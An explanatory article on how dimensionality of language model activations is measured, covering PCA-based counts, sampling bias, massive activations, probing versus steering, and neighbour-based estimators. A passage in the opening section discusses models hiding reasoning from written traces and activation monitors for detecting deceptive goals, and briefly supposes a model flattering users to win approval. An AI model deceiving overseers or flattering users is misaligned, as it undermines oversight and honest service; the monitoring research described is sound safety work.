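# What low-dimensional structure in activations can and cannot reveal about model goals

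## What does "low-dimensional" mean for a language model's activations?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers treat each list as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. They often report that the points occupy only a small part of this space, or that a trait such as refusal or deception lies along a single line through it. Researchers call both findings "low-dimensional". AI safety researchers care about them because a simple structure inside a model might be easier to inspect than the model's behaviour, and might reveal what the model is working towards before it acts.

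The name covers several different measurements, though, and a model can come out low on one and high on another.

### From text to a cloud of points

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's first vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the *residual stream*. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the last token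 of a sentence can hold information about the whole sentence. The vector for one token at one layer is called an *activation*.

Experiments collect activations from many texts. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran three chat models on 2,000 Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative, and kept the activation at the last token of each review, from a layer a little under halfway through the model. Each review gives one point, and together the points form a cloud. The texts used to produce the cloud are its *stimulus set*. A stimulus set is also a *contrast set* if it consists of two groups meant to differ in only one property, as these reviews do.

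The individual numbers in an activation don't necessarily mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and rotating the model's weights to match, would not change the model's behaviour. A useful count of dimensions therefore has to depend on the shape of the cloud of activations, not its orientation.

### Three counts for one cloud

The *ambient dimension* is the length of the activation vector, which is set by the model's design and is the same for every text. The *linear dimension* is the number of straight axes needed to capture most of the variance in the activations. The *intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the activations lie.

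The difference between the last two matters in neuroscience as well, where researchers also record many units at once and look for structure in the result. In *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, Perich (2026) explains it with a printed article. On a flat sheet the article is two-dimensional. Fold the sheet into a paper crane and it takes three dimensions to describe the shape, but the sheet is still intrinsically two-dimensional, and anyone who wants to read the article has to unfold it. (Perich's term for the linear dimension is "embedding dimensionality".)

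Grid cells, neurons in a rat's brain that fire at a regular pattern of places as the animal moves around, provide a real example. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 149 of them together, so each moment of activity was a point with 149 coordinates. Six straight axes held a particularly large share of the variance. Within those six dimensions the points lay on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where two angles fix a position. A torus is one connected piece with two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. The team tested for these features and found all of them in each of the six groups of grid cells they examined while the rats foraged. The features persisted over a wider range of scales than anything in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

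Perich holds that the activity can validly be called 149-dimensional, six-dimensional or two-dimensional, and that the most useful description depends on the purpose. The two angles are enough to decode where the rat is, but someone who wants to know how other brain regions might use the signal also needs to know the shape of the torus and how it sits in the larger space. Perich adds that low counts are partly to be expected when animals do narrow laboratory tasks. The same concern applies to language models when researchers feed them a narrow range of texts.

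*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar structure in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku while studying how the model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. To predict a break, the model has to track the number of characters since the last one. For each count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the residual stream at an early layer over many texts. Six axes held 95% of the variance of these 150 averages, and within those six dimensions the averages traced a twisting curve. The curve's intrinsic dimension is one, because a single number, the count, locates a point on it.

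Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single number takes up six dimensions because a straight line represents 150 values poorly. Either the vectors at the far end of the line have to be very long, or neighbouring counts sit too close together to tell apart. A curve that winds through extra dimensions keeps the neighbours apart while all the vectors stay about the same length. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a similar spiral in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, though much deeper in the network.

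Averaging Haiku's activations over texts keeps the variation due to one quantity and removes nearly everything else that varies between them. Six is therefore the linear dimension of these averages, not of Haiku's activations in general.

### Reading, steering and removing

Many claims about low dimension concern particular *directions*, which are lines through activation space, or *subspaces*, which are the flat spaces that several directions span. *Math for AI safety* (Lionel Levine, 2026) gives the example of stopping a model's computation at the last token of the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...", where the activation is h.

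A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from h. A linear probe with direction w and threshold c predicts a plural subject when w·h exceeds c. *Steering* adds a vector v to h. If this makes "are" more likely relative to "is", v steers towards the plural. *Ablation* removes the part of h along a direction. For a unit vector v, ablation replaces h with h − (v·h)v.

Steering and ablation intervene on the model, whereas probing does not. Levine warns that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property, and that only an intervention can show that the network uses the direction.

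### More features than dimensions

The number of dimensions is a poor guide to how many concepts a model represents, mainly because of *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network can store far more features (properties such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog") than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) points out that the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network could use these directions to store the additional features.

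When a space holds more features than dimensions, the features interfere with each other. Levine draws five features in a plane as the spokes of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, measuring the first along its direction gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of 1. Errors of this size are tolerable as long as few features are present at once.

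*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover the features. Its smallest example packs two features into one dimension. Let each feature be 0 or 1, mostly 0, and store only the difference f₁ − f₂. A positive number means the first feature is present, and a negative number means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel to zero, which is rare. But this decoder treats positive and negative numbers differently, so it is not linear. A linear probe on the same number can account for at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare they are, so a probe's weak performance is poor evidence that a feature is missing.

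Requiring features to be linearly readable is less restrictive in larger spaces. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that even under this requirement, a layer can store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons. In the bounds that Shi and colleagues collect, the width a layer needs grows roughly with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

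Researchers disagree about whether trained networks do this. The hypothesis arose largely to explain neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now attributes the best-known cases to ordinary flaws in the design of one image model and to weak tools for studying it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons in language models rarely add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. Both arguments are about individual neurons, but many neurons across many layers share the residual stream's dimensions. Even if each neuron handles only one concept, their outputs may not be perpendicular there.

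### Three claims that can come apart

"Low-dimensional" can mean that the cloud of activations has few dimensions, that a few directions are enough to read a property, or that a few directions are enough to control a behaviour. The *readout dimension* is the smallest number of directions from which a probe recovers the property as well as it does from the whole activation. The *steering dimensionality* is the dimension of the smallest subspace through which one can reliably induce and suppress the behaviour.

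The claims are only loosely connected, as a hypothetical model with just three numbers in its activation illustrates. Half of the requests it receives are harmful and half are harmless.

| Coordinate | Average on harmful requests | Average on harmless requests | Standard deviation within each group | Effect on the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 100 | sets the topic of the answer |
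| B | +1 | −1 | 0.1 | none |
| C | +1 | −1 | 5 | the model refuses if C is above 0 |

Coordinate A holds more than 99% of the variance, so the cloud has a linear dimension of one, but A carries no information about harm. B separates harmful from harmless requests almost without error, but changing it never affects whether the model refuses. C controls refusal. Adding 20 to C makes the model refuse almost every request, and subtracting 20 makes it refuse almost none. However, C is a weak probe for harm, ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

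If we delete B and C, the cloud is still one-dimensional, but we can no longer read harm from it or use it to control refusal. Deleting only C leaves harm readable but gives us no way to control refusal. If we delete only B, we can still control refusal, but we can barely read harm from what remains. Suppose we instead keep all three and add a thousand coordinates that vary as widely as A and are unrelated to harm. The cloud then has about a thousand dimensions, and we can still read harm from B and control refusal with C as well as before.

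The toy example also shows why two standard methods for finding a direction can give different results. The *mean difference* subtracts one group's average activation from the other's. The result is 2 along B and 2 along C, so steering with it changes C and therefore refusals. The best linear probe divides each difference by the variance within the groups, which gives 200 along B and 0.08 along C. This direction is almost entirely along B, so steering with it has almost no effect.

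Sadeghi and Becker tested for this split between reading and steering in real models, using a series of directions ranging from the variance-adjusted probe to the mean difference. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction would seem better only because it was applied more strongly. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that steered best lay closer to the mean difference than the ones that read best, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model choosing between conflicting instructions, where the direction with the strongest linear separation steered poorly and caused refusals and repetition. The same direction may still read and steer well in some cases, but success at reading does not necessarily mean success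 at steering. *Representation Without Control* (2026) accordingly treats the two tests together as stronger evidence than either alone.

The three questions also have different answers for Haiku's character count. A linear probe, which uses a single direction, recovers the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. The average activations for each count lie on a curve that spans about six dimensions. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activations in those six dimensions with the average for a different count, the model changed where it broke the line. Six directions are therefore enough to control the count, though fewer might also work.

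### Traits and goals

A *trait* is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as refusing or flattering. A *goal* is an outcome that a model's choices would promote across varied situations, including untested ones. A model with the trait of flattering its users might do so to win approval, in which case it should stop with a user who dislikes flattery. It might instead have picked up the habit from its training data and not be promoting any outcome.

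Levine illustrates the gap with a thermostat, whose apparent goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature depends on the equipment it controls. If you connect its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep cooling a room that is already too cold.

We can't determine a system's goal from its behaviour alone, because its behaviour also depends on its beliefs. Levine imagines a delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the customer's address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. A drone built to cause accidents could do the same thing. Without further assumptions, many combinations of goals and beliefs are consistent with the same behaviour.

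Developers can ask a language model for its reasons or read the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Safety teams rely on that written reasoning, but it is becoming less dependable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and gives this as a reason to build monitors that inspect activations directly. If a goal, or the intention to deceive, occupied a few stable directions, such a monitor could check them at every token, even when the model had not yet done anything wrong. Developers might then be able to distinguish a mistaken system from a malicious one before either acted.

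## How do PCA and the participation ratio count dimensions?

The linear dimension of a cloud of activations is the number of straight axes that hold most of its variance, and researchers define "most" in several ways. Their methods all start with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the axes and measures the variance along each one. The methods then use different formulas to reduce these variances to one number, which can be 4, 20, 81 or 101 for the same cloud.

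### From activations to eigenvalues

Suppose we record activations with 4,096 coordinates on 2,000 texts and put them in a table with a row for each text and a column for each coordinate. PCA first *centres* the table by subtracting each column's average, which moves the mean activation to the origin. It then computes the *covariance matrix* XᵀX/P, where X is the centred table and P is the number of texts. The diagonal entries of this matrix are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries measure how much each pair of coordinates varies together.

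Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular axes, its eigenvectors, and the cloud's coordinates along different axes are uncorrelated. The variance along an axis is its *eigenvalue*. The first principal component is the axis along which the cloud varies most. The second is the axis of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. The sorted list of eigenvalues is the *spectrum*.

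For example, four texts might give the two-coordinate activations (12, 11), (8, 9), (11, 12) and (9, 8). Their average is (10, 10), so the centred points are (2, 1), (−2, −1), (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Each coordinate has a variance of 2.5, and the covariance between the two is 2. The covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of 4.5 along the diagonal where both coordinates rise together and 0.5 perpendicular to it. The first axis therefore accounts for 90% of the variance.

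Without centring, the eigenvalues would have been 204.5 and 0.5, because the first axis would mostly have measured the cloud's distance from the origin. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses these methods to compare how varied language models' answers are. It centres its data for this reason and reports smaller dimension counts when the data are not centred.

### Four counts from one spectrum

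The *rank* is the number of eigenvalues above zero. It is rarely useful for real activations, since an axis with a trace of noise counts as much as the one with the most variance.

The *variance-threshold count* is the smallest number of axes whose eigenvalues add up to a chosen share of the total, often 90% or 95%. The six axes for Haiku's character count were a count of this kind, at 95%. Recanatesi, Bradde and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent measure of system dimensionality*, object that the choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They regard the *participation ratio* as a more natural measure:

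PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λs are the eigenvalues. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly D. A tiny extra eigenvalue barely changes it, whereas the rank jumps to D + 1. The formula can also be written as 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …), where each p is an axis's share of the total variance. The sum in the denominator is the chance that two randomly chosen bits of variance lie along the same axis.

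The fourth count, the *effective rank*, also uses shares. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, define it as e to the power H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …) is the entropy of the shares. They prove that it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and equals the rank only if all the nonzero shares are equal.

Now take a cloud with one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1, so that the total variance is 200.

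| Count | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank | 1 + 100 nonzero eigenvalues | 101 |
| 90% variance threshold | 180 needed: 100 from the first axis, then 80 axes with 1 each | 81 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | H = ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 200 = ½ ln 400, so e to the power H is √400 | 20 |
| Participation ratio | 200² / (100² + 100 × 1²) = 40,000 / 10,100 | 3.96 |

All of these counts are correct. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so the largest one dominates, while the entropy gives more weight to the many small ones. The threshold count depends mostly on the threshold, and at 50% of the variance it would be 1 instead of 81.

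The top four axes here hold 51.5% of the variance, so a participation ratio of 4 does not mean that four axes hold nearly all of it. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule of thumb that the top axes, up to the participation ratio, typically explain 70–80% of the variance. The rule fails when the spectrum has a single dominant eigenvalue and a long tail. Language models often produce such spectra, for reasons given below.

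The counts can also differ when the spectrum falls off smoothly. Suppose there are infinitely many eigenvalues and the k-th is 1/k². Recanatesi and colleagues' formula for such power laws gives a participation ratio of exactly 2.5. Reaching 90% of the variance takes 6 axes, reaching 99% takes 61, and the rank is infinite.

"Effective rank" is also ambiguous, because its value depends on which matrix is used. Roy and Vetterli compute the shares from a matrix's singular values. For a centred table of activations, these are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, so the spectrum above becomes one value of 10 and a hundred of 1. The effective rank is then about 89 for the table and 20 for its covariance matrix. Readers need to check which matrix a paper used.

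### Too few texts make the cloud look flatter

All these counts describe the sample, which usually has fewer dimensions than the distribution of activations it came from. After centring, P texts can't give a rank or participation ratio above P − 1. *Intention Collapse* (2026) reports participation ratios for what it calls a model's intention states, using up to 200 examples and many more coordinates than examples. With 25 examples, the fewest it uses, the ratio can't exceed 24. The paper acknowledges the problem and checks its trends against different sample sizes and other estimators.

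The bias sets in well before that ceiling. To see its size, suppose the cloud spreads evenly over d dimensions and every activation has length 1. Up to a constant, the denominator of the participation ratio is the sum of squared dot products over all pairs of texts, including each text paired with itself. Two different texts have a squared dot product of 1/d on average, but a text paired with itself always gives 1. There are P of these self-pairs and P(P − 1) others, so the denominator is P + P(P − 1)/d. The numerator is P². Dividing, we get

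naive PR ≈ dP / (d + P − 1), or roughly dP / (d + P).

A cloud with 1,000 dimensions therefore looks 167-dimensional with 200 texts and 500-dimensional with 1,000 texts. Getting within 10% of the true dimension takes about 9,000 texts. With 200 texts, a cloud with 10,000 dimensions would score 196, so a tenfold difference in true dimension would change the score by less than a fifth.

The same bias appears in the eigenvalues. *Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016), a review, considers uncorrelated variables with a variance of 1, so every true eigenvalue is 1. With four observations per variable, the sample eigenvalues spread out between 0.25 and 2.25. Some axes look wide and others narrow purely by chance, which lowers the participation ratio to 80% of its true value.

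Chun and colleagues derive a more general rule for neuroscience, where experimenters record a sample of neurons as well as a sample of stimuli. If they record Q neurons, and the true participation ratio is γ, then

1/naive PR ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ.

The smallest of the three numbers limits the result. For a language model we can record every coordinate, so only the number of texts causes bias.

Their correction removes the source of the error, the self-pairs and their equivalents, by computing the averages in the numerator and denominator only over combinations of different texts. It does the same for neurons when these are also a sample. Each average is then unbiased, though their ratio still has a small bias.

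They tested the correction on synthetic data with 50 true dimensions and added noise. With 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the naive estimate would be about 29 by the rule above. The corrected estimate stayed near 50 over a wide range of input and neuron counts, with a slight bias only when one of the counts was very small.

The researchers also tested a language model, Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages, including English, Japanese and Kazakh. They recorded the model's 4,096-entry activation at the last token of each sentence, counted dimensions separately for each language, and averaged the results. Since nobody knows the true dimension, they checked whether a random subset of the sentences gave the same estimate as the full set. The corrected estimate was nearly constant, whereas the naive one depended strongly on the size of the subset. With a tenth of the sentences, about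 48 per language, the naive estimate was much too low at every layer but still showed the broad rise and fall from layer to layer. Naive estimates can therefore be used to compare layers if the number of texts is the same, even where the absolute numbers are unreliable.

The correction accounts for the number of texts in the sample, but it can't make up for kinds of text that the sample leaves out.

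### A few huge coordinates can dominate the variance

Even with plenty of texts, a few tokens can determine the spectrum. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a very few entries in the activations of many models are far larger than the rest, sometimes 100,000 times larger. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in two fixed coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or line break, with values that hardly depend on the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) attributes to the 2024 paper the definition that a model has massive activations if its largest entry exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median.

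Suppose one token in a hundred has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate, where all other tokens have 0, and 4,000 other coordinates each have a variance of 1. The first coordinate has a variance of 9,900, more than twice the total variance of the others, and the participation ratio is about 2. Without those unusual tokens, the participation ratio is 4,000.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that this collapse is unavoidable. They analyse the activations of all the tokens in one text, without subtracting the mean. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The top axis holds at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. If the text has 100 tokens and the first activation is 100 times as long as each of the others, that share is at least 99%, whatever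 directions the other 99 activations point in.

They also tested the effect by intervention in LLaMA3 8B, where the first layer's feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) produces the huge values at the starting token. When they removed the block's output at that token only, the entropy of the spectrum stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, so most of the apparent low dimensionality in this model came from one token.

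Follow-up papers describe how little information the huge values carry. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that once a massive activation emerges at a particular layer, the token's activation keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that a single entry in the input of one feed-forward block triggers the massive activation when its value passes a certain level. The widest axis of a cloud that includes such tokens may therefore mostly separate starting tokens and a few punctuation marks from all other tokens.

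Similar outliers affected earlier models. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) calls them "rogue dimensions" and shows that they distort measures of similarity. In most layers of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two tokens at the start of a text was above 0.99 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

The usual remedy is to drop the affected tokens. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) discards the starting token and then any token whose squared length exceeds 20 times the median for its layer. The exact cut-off makes no difference because there is a wide gap between the affected tokens and the rest. Recording only the last token of each text also avoids the starting token, but it can still include other affected tokens. In a model like LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop is also affected, and a one-sentence text may end on it.

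### High variance does not mean high importance

A model can depend heavily on axes that hold little of the variance. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) tested this in GPT-2, where 2 of 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance after an early layer. Keeping only the top 8 dimensions, with about 95% of the variance, raised the model's perplexity to 3,441, which means it was as uncertain about the next token as if it were guessing among 3,441 equally likely tokens. Intact GPT-2 typically scores in the tens.

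The paper's explanation is less convincing than its experiment. It defines a direction's importance as variance times sensitivity, where sensitivity is how much the output changes when the activation moves along that direction. It reports that sensitivity is about the same in every direction and concludes that importance is spread broadly. But by this definition, if sensitivity were uniform, importance would be concentrated wherever the variance is.

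*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a better idea of what the top axis does. In eight models, the researchers replaced each activation's value along the first principal component, either with its overall average or with its average at the same position in the text. They then measured the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, for which lower is better. Five of the models show the range of results:

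| Model | Unedited loss | Overall average | Average for the position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.759 | 3.089 | 2.761 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.968 | 3.379 | 3.271 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 |

Fixing the first component at its overall average seriously damaged performance, whereas the same edit to a random direction changed the loss by less than 0.02 in every model. In GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, using the average for each position instead restored almost all of the performance. Performance in these models therefore depends on the value being large in the right place and small elsewhere, but almost not at all on how it varies between texts. In Pythia-6.9B and Qwen the position average was not enough, perhaps because their large values do not always fall at the same position.

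This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that massive activations act as constants the model needs, and that they also draw the attention layers towards their tokens. So a coordinate can be essential to the model while carrying almost no information about the input text. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) also found a few coordinates that accuracy depends on heavily, by setting single coordinates to zero throughout a model.

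*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) measured how many dimensions of the residual stream a model needs to keep its perplexity within 5% of normal. Every model tested needed 70–90% of the full width, with no sharp cutoff. In one model, the two highest-variance axes of the final layer held 90% of the variance but almost none of the function, which was spread over about 400 low-variance directions. The number of dimensions needed also depended on which function was measured, ranging from about 5 to about 400 for the same activations. Common tokens needed fewer dimensions than rare ones.

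Massive activations are only part of the reason. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) finds that features tend to account for more of the variance when they are simple, common in the training data or learned early. *Representation biases* (2025) suggests that complex features account for less because a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several non-equivalent ways. It may use many of them at once, which spreads the variance thinly over many dimensions. PCA then tends to pick out the simple features. If a model has a goal in the sense used here, that goal is probably a complex feature, and its share of the variance could be tiny.

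### Counts that depend on the choice of coordinates

Rotating the activation space need not affect a model's behaviour, so it should not affect the count of dimensions either. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix stay the same under rotation, because rotation moves the principal axes without changing the variance along them. Rotation might spread a massive activation over thousands of coordinates, but the largest eigenvalue would not change.

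*Parallel analysis*, a popular way to choose how many components to keep, can fail the test. It keeps only the components that are larger than chance would produce. The permutation version estimates chance by shuffling each column of the table separately, which preserves the values in each coordinate but destroys the correlations between coordinates. It then keeps the leading components whose eigenvalues exceed, say, the 95th percentile of those from shuffled tables.

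Rotating the coordinates can change the count that shuffling gives, even though the cloud and its spectrum stay the same. A large cloud with the same shape as the four-text example has variances of 2.5, a covariance of 2, and eigenvalues of 4.5 and 0.5. Shuffling removes the covariance, so both shuffled eigenvalues are about 2.5. The first component, at 4.5, easily exceeds this, so the count is one. Rotating the coordinates by 45° lines them up with the principal axes. The variances are then 4.5 and 0.5, and there is no covariance for shuffling to remove. The largest shuffled eigenvalue is now at least 4.5, so the first component does not exceed it and the count is zero.

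Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, measured how often this happens. Karasan rotated the hidden coordinates of small open models, adjusted the weights to keep the outputs the same, and ran the models on passages from three question-answering datasets. In the cleanest comparison, which used four models and only centred the activations, the component count changed for 1,141 of 1,200 passages, although the spectrum was identical apart from rounding error.

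In the main experiment, which covered five models and also rescaled each coordinate, the median change was 2 components, from a typical count of 39. The method used the selected components to judge whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question. Even with such small changes in the count, rotation reversed 26% of these judgements in the median comparison. Repeating the shuffle with new random numbers, without rotation, reversed none of 1,200 judgements.

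A better shuffle would not solve the problem. Karasan proves that no reference built from the data alone can preserve the values in each coordinate, behave consistently under every rotation and also remove the correlations. For example, evenly spread random noise with the same total variance is consistent under rotation but does not preserve the original values.

Rotating the activations does not change the rank, the variance-threshold count, the participation ratio or the entropy-based effective rank, because these depend only on eigenvalues or singular values. Analysts commonly standardise the activations first, rescaling each coordinate to have the same variance. Rotation can then change every measure except the rank, because the result depends on which coordinates the model uses. Rotation does not affect Chun and colleagues' correction for the number of texts, which uses only dot products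 between activations. It can affect their additional correction for unrecorded neurons, which treats coordinates individually, but that correction is unnecessary for a language model when every coordinate is recorded.

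## How do nearest-neighbour and manifold estimators count dimensions?

Counts based on eigenvalues overestimate the dimension of a curved cloud of points. For example, they give six for Haiku's character counts, whose intrinsic dimension is one. Estimators of intrinsic dimension try to recover the lower number. Most use distances between neighbouring points, because a small enough patch of a smooth surface is nearly flat. They work well on clouds with few dimensions, many points and no noise, but can be far off otherwise.

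### Two distances per point

Suppose points lie evenly along a line, and we count how many are within a distance r of one of them. Doubling r doubles the count. On a flat sheet, doubling r multiplies the count by four, and in a solid block by eight. In d dimensions the count grows as r to the power d, so we can find d by measuring how fast the count grows as r increases.

One way to estimate dimension is to count the pairs of points closer than r and plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. The slope is the *correlation dimension*, but it can depend on the range of r. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, Levina and Bickel (2004) tried this on 481 video frames of a rotating hand and got 3.9 over one range and 19.7 over another.

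Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced *TwoNN*, which uses only two distances for each point: r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest. Assume that the density of points is constant out to r₂. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds a number u only if the nearest neighbour falls in the smaller ball of radius r₂/u, which has a fraction 1/uᵈ of the volume. Therefore

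P(r₂/r₁ > u) = 1/uᵈ.

This is a Pareto law. The density does not appear in it, because packing the points more tightly shrinks both distances by the same factor. The logarithm of the ratio follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/d, which gives the estimate

d ≈ 1 / (average of ln(r₂/r₁)).

An average log ratio of 0.10 gives an estimate of 10 dimensions, and 0.02 gives 50. The second neighbour is typically about 10% farther away than the first in ten dimensions, 2% farther in fifty, and 1% farther in a hundred. With so many dimensions, small errors in the ratios change the estimate a lot.

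Facco and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the Pareto law instead of averaging, and left out the largest 10% of the ratios. With 2,500 points, they estimated 2.01 dimensions for a sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, and 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces they had joined so that it had no edges.

The serious errors in these estimates are systematic, and the standard error does not include them. Random error is rarely a problem, because the standard error is about d/√n for an estimated dimension d and n points. An estimate of 50 from 2,000 texts would have a standard error of about 1.1.

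### Larger neighbourhoods

The *Levina–Bickel estimator* is older and uses the k nearest neighbours of each point. If T₁ to Tₖ are their distances, in increasing order, the estimate at that point is

dₖ = (k − 1) / [ln(Tₖ/T₁) + ln(Tₖ/T₂) + … + ln(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁)].

This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of d that makes the observed distances most probable. For three neighbours at distances 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the estimate is 7.4. With k = 2, the formula reduces to 1 divided by a single log ratio.

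Levina and Bickel averaged these estimates over all points and over every k from 10 to 20. This averaging inflates the result by a factor of about (k − 1)/(k − 2), which is 2 for three neighbours and 1.125 for ten. MacKay and Ghahramani later corrected this by averaging the reciprocals and then inverting the average, as TwoNN does.

Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022) proposed *GRIDE* in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*. It again uses one ratio of distances per point, but between more distant neighbours, usually the n-th and the 2n-th. The ball reaching the 2n-th neighbour has about twice the volume of the one reaching the n-th, so in d dimensions the ratio of their radii is about 2 to the power 1/d. For example, the 64th neighbour is about 7% farther away than the 32nd in ten dimensions, and 1.4% farther in fifty. The exact estimate again maximises a likelihood, which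 requires a numerical search. With the first and second neighbours, GRIDE is the same as TwoNN.

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) applies TwoNN to transformers trained on proteins and images. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) applies TwoNN, GRIDE and the Levina–Bickel estimator to 28 language models.

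The number of neighbours sets the *neighbourhood scale*, which can greatly change the estimated dimension. Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a spiral in three dimensions and added noise to every coordinate. Before the noise, a single number determines each point's position, so they take the true dimension to be one.

| Neighbours compared | Estimated dimension |
| --- | --- |
| 1st and 2nd (TwoNN) | 2.99 |
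| 2nd and 4th | 3.01 |
| 100th and 200th | 2.70 |
| 250th and 500th | 1.56 |
| 750th and 1,500th | 1.00 |

In small neighbourhoods, the noise makes the spiral look like a solid three-dimensional cloud. It looks like a one-dimensional curve only in much larger neighbourhoods. The fourth estimate is more than 50% too high, yet its confidence interval runs only from 1.557 to 1.562.

But neighbourhoods can also be too large. When the team filled cubes evenly with points and added no noise, the estimates fell towards 1 as the neighbourhoods grew to cover the whole cube. Researchers therefore often look for a *plateau*, a range of scales over which the estimate hardly changes. Facco and colleagues varied the scale by discarding points, which moves the remaining neighbours farther apart. Starting with 1,032 images of handwritten 2s, they found a plateau at 13.4 dimensions when they kept 300 to 500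 images. The full set gave a higher estimate, which they attribute to noise.

### Local PCA and persistent homology

*Local PCA* applies PCA to one small patch of the cloud at a time. For each point, we collect the neighbours within some distance, compute the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, and count the large ones. We then average the counts over all points. Local PCA uses the directions in which the neighbours lie as well as their distances, which are all that neighbour ratios use.

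A circle is a one-dimensional curve, but its two axes have equal variance, so ordinary PCA counts two dimensions. On a 60° arc of the circle, one axis holds about 98% of the variance, so local PCA with a 95% threshold correctly counts one. A 99% threshold still gives two, and so does a 95% threshold on a much longer arc. Levina and Bickel consider local PCA useful for exploring data but not for reliable estimates, because the result depends so heavily on the patch and threshold chosen. The number of neighbours also limits the count, as the number of texts does in ordinary PCA, so 20 neighbours give at most 19 dimensions.

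*Persistent-homology dimension* measures how the cloud's points connect as equal-sized balls around them grow. When two balls touch, their points join into one cluster, and eventually all the points form a single cluster. Persistent homology records the distances between points at which clusters merge. These distances equal the lengths of the links in the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest network that connects all the points.

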